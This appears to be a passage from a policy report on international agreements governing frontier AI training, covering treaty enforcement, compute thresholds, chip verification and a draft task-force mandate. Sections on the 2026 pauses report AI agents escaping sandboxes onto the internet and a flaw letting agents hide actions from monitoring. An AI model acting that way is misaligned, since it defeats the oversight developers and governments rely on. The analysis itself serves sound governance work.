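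Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that governments may be choosing commitments that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts, finds few, and decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras may now be playing easier pieces. Similarly, governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break.

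Downs and colleagues define the *depth* of an agreement as how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that most treaties are shallow, so governments would gain little by cheating and rarely need to punish it.

They illustrate this with a model of two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 percent and promise each other to cut it. Deeper cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. If a country cheats, the other suspends the agreement for *T* rounds. Let *G* be what the cheat gains in one round and *L* what it loses in each round of punishment. Cheating does not pay as long as

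*G* ≤ *L* × (δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*)

where δ is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. With δ at 0.95, the figure in the model, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a punishment of two rounds and 19 for one that never ends. In the example used by Downs and colleagues, two rounds are enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 percent. Even a permanent breakdown can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The percentages depend on the assumptions, but the direction does not: the more an agreement asks, the more its members must be able to hurt a cheat.

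Defenders of the softer approach reply that punishment is often unavailable. Trade sanctions hurt the country that imposes them and work well only against weak states, so a forum that insists on penalties may get no agreement. A shallow agreement can also deepen. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in the chemicals that damage it, but in a 1987 protocol its parties agreed to halve the main ones, and they later agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues could answer that the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so the deeper cuts came with a penalty.

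Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without a treaty, but it's still the right thing to ask about. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) draws a related distinction between *compliance*, when behaviour matches a rule, and *effectiveness*, when the rule has changed behaviour. Most leading AI developers already published reports on their models' capabilities and risks before the Paris call asked signatories to do so. Even if every company that signed complies, the call may have changed little.

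Comparisons of binding and non-binding agreements don't clearly favor either kind. Binding conventions from the 1970s had done little about river pollution entering the North Sea. In 1987 ministers promised, without a treaty, to roughly halve the flow of nutrients and hazardous substances into the sea by 1995. Several countries made large cuts in phosphorus, though most missed the target for nitrogen. A 1998 collection of case studies edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff suggests that non-binding promises can help because governments unsure whether they can meet an ambitious target will accept it more readily if missing it would not break the law.

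The broadest evidence, a review of 224 studies by Steven Hoffman and colleagues called *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), favours enforcement. Treaties on trade and finance mostly worked, while those on the environment, human rights and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice associated with better results. The selection problem affects this finding too, because governments may accept penalties mainly on subjects where they already want to cooperate. Non-binding promises seem most useful when governments want a result but doubt they can deliver it, and least useful when each government would gain by cheating.

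### Who gains from delay

Some American critics of dialogue with China argue that the talks themselves do harm. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, set out their case in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. They say Beijing has an incentive to concede very little, and that long negotiations delay changes to a status quo it likes. Kimmel adds that either government might want talks without results, for instance to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

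The Six-Party Talks give the critics some support. While North Korea was disabling its plutonium plants, it was working on another route to a bomb, and in November 2010 it showed American visitors a uranium enrichment plant. But without the talks, North Korea would probably still have built that plant, and it would probably also have kept running its plutonium reactor, which stayed off until 2013.

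Delay helps whichever side is moving faster outside the meetings, which in AI could be either country. The objection is strongest when one government gives something up just to keep the other in the talks. Washington made no such concession before the Shenzhen summit and tightened its chip controls.

Supporters of dialogue argue that contact builds channels that governments will need in a crisis. Kimmel wants to start with easy exchanges of information and work up to closer technical and political cooperation, but he acknowledges that such channels have failed during past disputes. In 2022 China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect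 the call.

A channel that exists only for emergencies is therefore a weak argument for talks. One that officials use every month for routine reports has a better chance of working, because they know each other and would notice if the reports stopped. The content of the exchange also matters. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to support the theft of trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of" helping their own companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusts the other to judge intent. Like North Korea's declaration, a promise about intent is weak because the other side can't verify it.

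### Who could put pressure on AI developers

Customers already react to published information about AI models, but mainly to faults that affect them. A company buying a model wants to know whether the model leaks data or makes mistakes, but has less reason to care that an earlier version attacked a stranger's website during testing. Governments are an exception, since they buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy from developers that reject outside evaluation.

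Insurers could charge more after a bad evaluation, or refuse cover. But they have little experience of large losses from AI, and some have begun to exclude AI from general policies, which removes their reason to check how a developer works. Clearer rules on liability, which the governments in the Paris call promised, would give developers more reason to buy cover. Even then, insurance would do little about the worst catastrophes, because a developer can't lose more than it owns, and the price of its insurance would not reflect damage far beyond that.

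The makers of advanced chips look most like the banks in the FATF's system. They are few, they know their largest customers, and nobody can train a frontier model without their products. But a bank can drop a few clients in a small country at little cost, and may face a heavy fine if it keeps them. A chip supplier that turned away a leading AI developer would lose one of its best customers, so it is unlikely to do this unless a law requires it, as American export controls already do for some sales to China. Those controls are enforcement by one government against its rival, so they can hardly serve as neutral pressure behind a joint agreement.

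A grey list for AI would have a similar problem. It might worry a small country that hoped to attract data centres by ignoring international rules, because it would need foreign investors. But investors are unlikely to leave the United States or China over a bad report on AI safety, because they are funding the race between those countries.

Other governments can offer peer review, and the network of AI safety institutes has the staff to start it. Members can examine how another member tests models and publish what they find, much as the FATF's assessors do. This could improve testing in many countries, but China is not in the network, and a critical report would not make either leading power give up an advantage.

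That leaves the United States and China with reciprocal steps. Neither can punish the other without hurting itself, but each has things the other wants, including information about accidents and restraint in what it trains. The steps would have to be small, and both governments would need a way to see them. The governments would also have to allow for how quickly a developer can reverse a step. North Korea needed months to restore what it had disabled at Yongbyon, while a developer can restart a paused training run within hours.

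## What talks on AI training could put on the agenda

Before two governments can take small reciprocal steps on AI training, they have to find parts of it they can discuss separately from the rest of AI policy. Copyright, jobs and faked videos mostly concern what people do with finished models. Export controls on chips affect training directly, but they belong to a larger trade dispute.

Governments can discuss a training run separately from their wider relationship more easily than they can discuss its commercial and military consequences. A run has a start date, a size and a location, and only a few developers can carry out the largest ones. Governments can therefore ask when a run will begin, how much computation it will use and how the developer will contain and test the model, without asking what the model is for. The more an agenda item would change the result of a run, the more it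 involves the governments' wider relationship.

The candidates below run roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Agenda item | What a government would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Tell the other side when a model in training or testing escapes or does harm | Some embarrassment, and a hint of what its companies are building |
| Shared test methods | Compare how its testers look for dangerous abilities | Secrecy about weaknesses in its tests |
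| Declarations of large runs | Announce runs above a set size in advance | Secrecy about timing and scale |
| Verification trials | Let outsiders try monitoring equipment at a chosen site | Some access to one data centre |
| Conditions for pausing | Agree beforehand on what would stop a run and what would restart it | Sole control over that decision |
| Agreed limits | Forbid or license runs above a set size | The chance to build better models that way |

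### Notices, tests and declarations

The planned US–China channel could carry incident notices, possibly many, once the two sides agree on what counts as an incident. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Forwarding every such case would make the serious ones hard to notice, but governments left free to choose might forward almost none.

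Some notices would help the recipient directly. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. A country gives up little by warning others about such a flaw, although intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep flaws secret and use them.

Test methods, which Bessent wants the US–China dialogue to cover, still need work. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe AI model testing as an immature science, in which a small change in a question's wording can significantly change the result. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer exam questions about biology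 and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Experts from rival countries could usefully work out which results would convince both governments.

Participants in the talks would have to be careful about what they shared, since a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is itself sensitive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for work that would not advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give the other side a chance to do harm, and concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. This suggests that participants could exchange testing procedures and error rates while keeping the test questions secret.

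Declaring large runs in advance would demand more of governments, because rivals would learn about future runs. Each government would also need to know what its own companies are planning. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made American developers report their largest runs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with domestic reporting. Companies would first notify their government of planned runs, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps later need approval. Governments could use those reports to make international declarations, but they would need to set the size above which a run must be declared.

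### Measuring the size of a run

Most proposals define size with a compute threshold, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for the computation *C* in a training run is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model learns from. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

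A model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 2×10^13 training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

Researchers often measure data centres in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed in practice, 100,000 of them would finish this run in about four weeks, and 10,000 would take nine months.

A compute threshold can be applied before training starts, because developers know roughly how much compute a run will use. A model's abilities become clear only later, sometimes after release, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26.

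Thresholds in proposals for international agreements vary much more. The lowest in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is 10^21 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists more recent proposals for bans that begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for controls on AI, co-wrote both a 2023 treaty draft that would regulate models from 10^21 FLOP and a later plan that would license them from 10^25 and ban them from 10^27. Governments would have to negotiate the threshold, because no scientific result determines it.

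### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. This table shows how much they would need two years later for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1×10^25 FLOP |
| 6 times | 2.8×10^24 FLOP |
| 16 times | 3.9×10^23 FLOP |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of past progress for the lowest rate. Other estimates reach 6 or 16 times a year. The estimates probably differ partly in what they include, since better training data and later fine-tuning can also improve a model, just as better algorithms can. After two years, the highest and lowest rates give results that differ by a factor of 28. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer,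 the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Negotiators also lack a reliable starting point. The companies that make the leading closed models do not publish how much computation they use, and there seem to be no public estimates for the closed models of 2026. There are estimates for some openly released models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4×10^24 FLOP.

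Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Belfield describes one that rises, so that it still covers only the few largest runs and leaves smaller developers alone. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to prevent anyone from reaching a dangerous level of ability, so their threshold would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. If a forum adopted a number without agreeing on its purpose, its members would disagree at the first review about whether to raise or lower it.

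Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could use broad tests to revise the threshold. The panel would lower it when a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without new legislation. Some researchers recommend a review every couple of months, which would be very hard in a consensus forum. The parties could instead write a yearly reduction into the text, so a member that wanted to stop it would need everyone's agreement.

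### What the threshold leaves out

The formula 6*ND* estimates the computation used in pre-training, when a model learns from a fixed body of text. In later reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, and generating them can take much of the computation. A threshold that counted only pre-training would have missed the runs that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026. Researchers disagree about whether to add later training to the total. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for it.

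Developers can also spread a run over several sites. If each data centre reported only its own share, a run of 10^26 FLOP spread evenly over ten sites would look like ten runs of 10^25. The rule therefore has to count all the compute that goes into one model, wherever it is used. New methods that need less communication between sites make distributed runs easier, and may eventually let developers use large numbers of consumer chips. Distributed runs would also make hardware-level monitoring harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a run is spread across providers.

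Excluding military and other state laboratories would leave both a political and a technical gap. If a forum covered only civilian AI, a government could move a training run into a defence laboratory, use the same chips and methods, and declare nothing. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they recognised the military importance of AI. They expect each of the two leading powers to suspect the other of hiding chips. A declaration that left out state laboratories would do little to ease that suspicion.

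### What outsiders can verify

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: checking that known chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically manageable. Inspectors could watch chips in declared data centres, have some of the declared work rerun as a check, and cut the power as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

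Hidden chips are harder to account for. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building in satellite pictures. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found all those above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could conceal a site with 10,000 chips or more.

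Whether outsiders could enforce a limit therefore depends on its size. At half their theoretical speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 operations in just over three weeks, but would need more than six years for 10^26. Enforcing a limit of 10^26 could rely mainly on spotting large buildings, whereas a limit of 10^24 would require accounting for nearly every chip. If the parties started at 10^26 and lowered the limit as training became more efficient, a threefold improvement each year would bring it down to what the hidden site could do in a year after about 20 months. With a 16-fold improvement each year, this would take 8 months.

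The chips can be only partly accounted for. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but this would still leave roughly a million untraced.

Several methods of checking declared sites are ready for a trial. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a data centre's network cables and records the traffic, so that both sides can later compare it with what the operator declared. The device would not help find undeclared chips. Electricity use is another possible signal, but it cannot on its own distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published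 a study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Experts could answer that question with measurements. They could run climate models and small training jobs at one site, without telling the monitoring team which was which, and count the team's mistakes. These jobs would supply test data, as earthquakes did in the seismologists' trials, without exposing a frontier run. Governments would still have to decide how many false alarms they could accept, as with the unexplained tremors of 1958.

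### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that a developer can stop a training run. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

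The best-documented pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving such work into offline environments.

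Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. If another government had stopped its own run in return, it might have spent those weeks waiting for a competitor that was already training again. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

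The companies also chose when to stop and what would justify starting again. An agreement on pausing would have to specify both, as well as who confirms that a run has stopped. The simplest version would cover only escapes. A developer that lost control of a model in training would stop the run, and its government would tell the other side when the run stopped and before it restarted. A pause because a model had become too capable would be far more demanding, since it would work as a limit.

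### When a limit should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks what should allow the parties to relax a limit on training. The arms control and environmental agreements he examined include terms for how an unhappy member can leave, but don't define an achievement that would end the agreement.

Finke compares seven kinds of condition for ending a limit on AI training by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how well they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is a more accurate guide, but governments will argue about how much progress is enough. If the condition is a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wants to keep the limit can prolong it by causing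 one.

Finke's solution is a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing the limit, and the parties would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A government could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Finke chose this notice period so that members could respond if an outsider started catching up.

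Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to be much harder. Under their draft, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This would protect the other members from a sudden race, but a government that fears being trapped may not join.

### What the proposals ask of a forum

The main published proposals would need very different institutions:

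| Proposal | Rule on training | What the forum would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a compute threshold | Let a network of AI safety institutes pause development |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Track chips, inspect data centres and restrict research |
| Belfield | National checks on the largest runs, then international monitoring | Build an inspection agency and tie chip imports to compliance |
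| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No training above a ceiling that experts can revise | Keep a chip registry and control access to computation |
| Finke | A temporary limit on computation | Create a body that proposes when to relax it |

Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, developers could continue above the threshold if auditors found the risks acceptable. The auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its management. This would be less demanding for developers than a fixed ban, but more demanding for the network of safety institutes, which now has no enforcement power and does not include China. Members would have to give the network authority over their own companies.

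Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement follows from that belief. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it. The agreement would ban training that used a quarter or more of the computation DeepSeek-R1 took, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a limit on computation alone would weaken each year. If sanctions failed to stop a project, members could use force.

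They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist, so they describe a path towards it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information. Later they would give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including data centre locations, and advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate the ban and test how to verify it only after these steps. A government that rejects the final agreement could still find the early stages worthwhile.

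Belfield proposes four institutions. National regulation would come first, followed by an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would promote access to AI and monitor safeguards. It would grow out of the safety institutes and summits, and eventually be able to hold trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that met its standards import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also run a joint project that took over frontier training.

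Belfield expects this to take "years or decades", and says the case for it would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computation or on scattered chips. He relies on access to chips as the incentive, which works best for countries that can't make their own. China would have to accept inspections backed by chip controls that the United States already uses against it. It would also have to accept an allied project that at first excluded it.

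### The case against limits

Trump objects that limits would sacrifice large benefits. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and promised to prevent rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. People who share this view think delaying AI would delay medical research and economic growth. They think governments should deal with specific harms as they appear rather than stop useful models because of a catastrophe that may never happen.

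Others worry mainly about who would benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead under their joint agreement, and that inspections could leak secrets. An American official who expects AI to decide the military balance could reasonably find these drawbacks unacceptable. A Chinese official could object that a limit on large training runs would leave American companies with the better models they had already trained.

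Some people who take the danger seriously also object to an early halt, because they believe more capable models could do much of the safety research and a halt would deprive researchers of their best tools. Scher and colleagues reply that a model strong enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust. Nobody can safely test in advance which side is right. Others object that computation is a poor measure of danger, because it is linked to ability only by an observed pattern, and a small model trained for hacking could do more harm than a large one trained for translation. Supporters of thresholds mostly accept this and use them to choose which models to examine, which is a good reason for a declaration but a weaker one for a ban.

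Civil liberties critics fear that monitoring AI chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede the risk, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of one company or state would concentrate power far more. This will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely soon, because the drawbacks of monitoring would begin at once, whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

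Most of these objections apply only weakly to incident notices or a trial with power meters. Governments that disagree about whether AI could end the world can still agree that they want to know when a model has broken into a hospital's computer systems.

### Talks and the speed of progress

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 percent success. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure models beyond about 16 hours, so nobody knows whether the newest models are still on this trend.

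If the length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year mandate like the one the autonomous-weapons group has just received. The Arctic science agreement took four years from mandate to signature, long enough for the length to grow about 4,000-fold. The trend might well slow before then, but even a much slower one would make a list of dangerous abilities out of date before most treaties entered into force.

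Talks can move quickly. The 1958 Geneva conference of experts on detecting nuclear tests finished in seven weeks, and the US–China dialogue on AI held its first session about four months after the presidents agreed to launch it. Agreeing on duties takes much longer than exchanging views, and ratification adds more time.

Delay harms some agenda items more than others. A contact list and a form for reporting incidents remain useful as models improve. Test methods need regular updates, which a working group can make without a new mandate. A numerical limit may be wrong by the time it takes effect, and the parties can't know how their interests will have changed by then. Finke assumes that China is about seven months behind the United States. If the gap is that small, a government that led at the start of a four-year negotiation could easily be second by the end and want a different limit.

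### Items for a narrow mandate

Incident notices and test methods fit a narrow mandate well, because both sides can gain from them without changing what they train. Verification trials fit too, although they require physical access. The host can choose the site and the jobs, and a without-prejudice clause can state that a successful trial commits nobody to a limit. A trial may be easier to agree on than declarations of real training runs, which require less access but reveal actual plans.

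Declarations of planned training runs could fit a narrow mandate or require a wider one. The leading country gives away more by making them, since its plans are worth more to its rival. Confidential notices that cover only size and timing, not method, might keep the exchange even enough for a narrow mandate. If the leader wanted something in return, such as the locations of the other side's state data centres, the negotiators would need a wider one.

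An agreement to stop a run after an escape could also be made on its own, provided that each side could see when the run stopped and restarted. Pauses that depend on a model's ability, and limits of any kind, need a larger bargain in which each side gains something elsewhere, as with the fishing rights and the railway. The United States would be giving up part of its lead, and China would want to know what would happen to the chip controls that hold it back. Bessent and He Lifeng already negotiate over chips and tariffs, so they could at least put together such a package, whereas a working group of engineers would have no authority to offer any part of it.

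## A worked design for talks on training

The terms of reference below are an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed them, and neither the United States nor China has said it would accept anything like them. They combine a scope, a set of seats and a task force in one short text so that readers can see where the design would run into difficulty.

### The closest published design

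*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the AI summits could become a lasting forum. It was written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. One co-author, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit. The many others include researchers in Beijing and Shanghai and staff of Google DeepMind. The co-authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

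Velasco and colleagues would split the AI summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones today. Track 2 would cover the public benefits of AI and include a wider range of countries. Governments would qualify for Track 1 by criteria such as their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, pool of experts and regulation. On that basis, they suggest the European Union and 15 countries: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies would also join Track 1, as observers if only countries can be members.

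| Decision | Options they compare | Their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Host invites; fixed criteria; core group plus guests; open to all | Criteria for Track 1, invitations for Track 2 |
| Agenda | Host decides; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; steering committee | Three hosts plan together, with a committee of Track 1 governments |
| Secretariat | Host's own team; small lasting team plus the host's staff; independent permanent office | Small lasting team plus the host's staff |

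The Track 1 committee would set the agenda on advanced AI, but each host would keep final authority over what its summit produces, and it is unclear who would prevail if they disagreed. The list of members is also awkward, because only Track 1 governments could bid to host, yet Switzerland, the host for 2027, is not on it. Taiwan is also missing, and none of the suggested criteria mentions making chips.

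In an update with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report that the series has grown and has named its hosts through 2028, but still relies on informal rules, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. Their design also leaves open several questions a task force needs answered, including what it may not discuss, how to handle an objection to a participant, and who must respond to its report.

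### Draft terms of reference

In this example, ten governments adopt these terms at the Geneva summit. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, the Swiss hope to hold the summit in the second quarter of 2027, but they had not fixed a date when they said this.

1. *Scope.* The task force examines how governments could notify each other of training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and of serious incidents in such runs, and how they could check these notices.
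2. *Exclusions.* The task force does not discuss:
   - whether anyone should limit, license or pause training runs;
   - export controls, tariffs or chip sales;
   - military uses of AI, or access to military and intelligence sites;
   - model parameters, training data, algorithms, or test questions about dangerous abilities;
   - the legal status of any government or territory.
3. *Without prejudice.* Taking part changes nobody's position on the status of a government or territory, and nobody may cite it as evidence for or against such a position. A successful trial commits no member to declare, limit or stop a training run.
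4. *Question.* At two agreed test sites, can outside monitors recognise at least 90 percent of training jobs, with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of other heavy computing jobs, without seeing the operator's code or data?
5. *Practice notices.* Each member whose developers have completed a run above the threshold sends the others a confidential notice about one that has ended. The secretariat publishes the number and dates of all notices, but not their contents.
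6. *Deadline.* The task force delivers interim figures in month six, when members also review the threshold, and a final report in month twelve. It then dissolves.
7. *Report.* Members agree by consensus on a main text of at most 20 pages about methods and results. Each may add an annex of its own.
8. *Reply.* Within 90 days of the interim and final reports, each member government answers every recommendation in writing by accepting it, rejecting it or stating conditions. The secretariat publishes the answers and names any government that has not replied.
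9. *Doubtful cases.* The chair decides whether a subject is within the scope, and two-thirds of the members can overrule the chair. Only consensus can remove an exclusion.

| Seat | Holders | Rights | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | The United States, China and eight others from the Track 1 list | Full, with a share in consensus | Each sends a technical specialist and an official with authority to act |
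| Observer | Other governments; the UN's scientific panel | Attend, submit papers, speak when the chair invites them | The seat lasts until a majority of members vote to end it |
| Expert | Up to twelve people in a personal capacity | Speak and draft technical passages | The chair invites; a majority can reject someone for lack of competence or a conflict of interest |
| Company | Developers, chipmakers and data centre operators | Attend sessions on trials and supply data, but leave when members draft | The chair invites; a majority can refuse |

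### Reasons and alternatives

The scope covers notices and checks because both leading powers could gain from them without training less. The main alternative, and the one many people who fear advanced AI want most, is to negotiate limits on training directly. Given Trump's position, that would probably keep the United States away. Critics could fairly object that the draft leaves out the most important question, but any later limit would also need a tested way to check compliance.

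Closing military sites to the task force also leaves a gap. Covering every run, whoever carries it out, would be technically better, but getting countries to agree to it would be much harder. As a compromise, the report could estimate what its methods would miss if those sites stayed closed.

Like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the without-prejudice clause stops participants from later using their cooperation as evidence. Leaving status out of the text would avoid an argument at the start, but in the cloning talks some governments saw silence about the disputed subject as approval.

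Ten members is a compromise. With only two, there would be no third party to run a trial, and including all sixteen candidates would bring more vetoes. Each member sends two people because of what Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both Washington and Beijing, the people who know how to test frontier models are often not the people with the power to make decisions. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the first American-Chinese AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Society thinks this is mainly why that channel did not survive the change of US administration. Before sending anyone, Beijing would have to choose which agency speaks for it on the risks of frontier models, which would be useful in itself.

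Experts speak for themselves so that the chair can choose them for what they know, and companies leave the room during drafting because they have a stake in the result. Velasco and colleagues would involve companies more closely. That might win the companies' support, but members would then find it harder to write anything a developer would dislike.

The chair should come from a country without a leading developer and serve for the whole year. India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the AI summit hosts from 2026 to 2028, could each lend a few staff. The Emirates are already due to co-chair the Geneva summit (Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026)). An established organisation such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, has more experienced staff, but China is not a member.

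The question contains numbers so that engineers can answer it, and those numbers also determine the size of the trial. If the monitors' true false-alarm rate were 5 percent, their chance of getting through 59 ordinary jobs without a false alarm would be 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. If they recognised only 90 percent of training jobs, their chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.90^29, also just under 5 percent. The trial therefore needs at least 88 jobs, and more if the monitors make any mistakes. The governments set the two percentages when they adopt the terms, and the figures are open to argument. At a site with 1,000 ordinary jobs a year, a 5 percent rate would mean 50 false alarms to explain.

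Twelve months gives the task force enough time to collect new data, unlike the seven weeks of 1958, but not enough to settle into a routine. Two years would be more comfortable, and Asia Society expects even the first US–China arrangements to take one to two years, but the models could change a great deal in that time. The national annexes follow the seismologists' example, although a single agreed text would have more influence.

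Each government replies separately because one that dislikes the report could block a joint reply. The task force could also send a copy to Bessent and He Lifeng. They have far more power to act on a recommendation, but they are not the main recipients because their dialogue has no duty to publish anything.

### A member demands talks on chip export controls

The exclusion is explicit, so the chair can refuse to discuss the subject, and the United States can block the exclusion's removal by objecting. China is the member most likely to raise it, but Singapore might too if it had a seat. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the American rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

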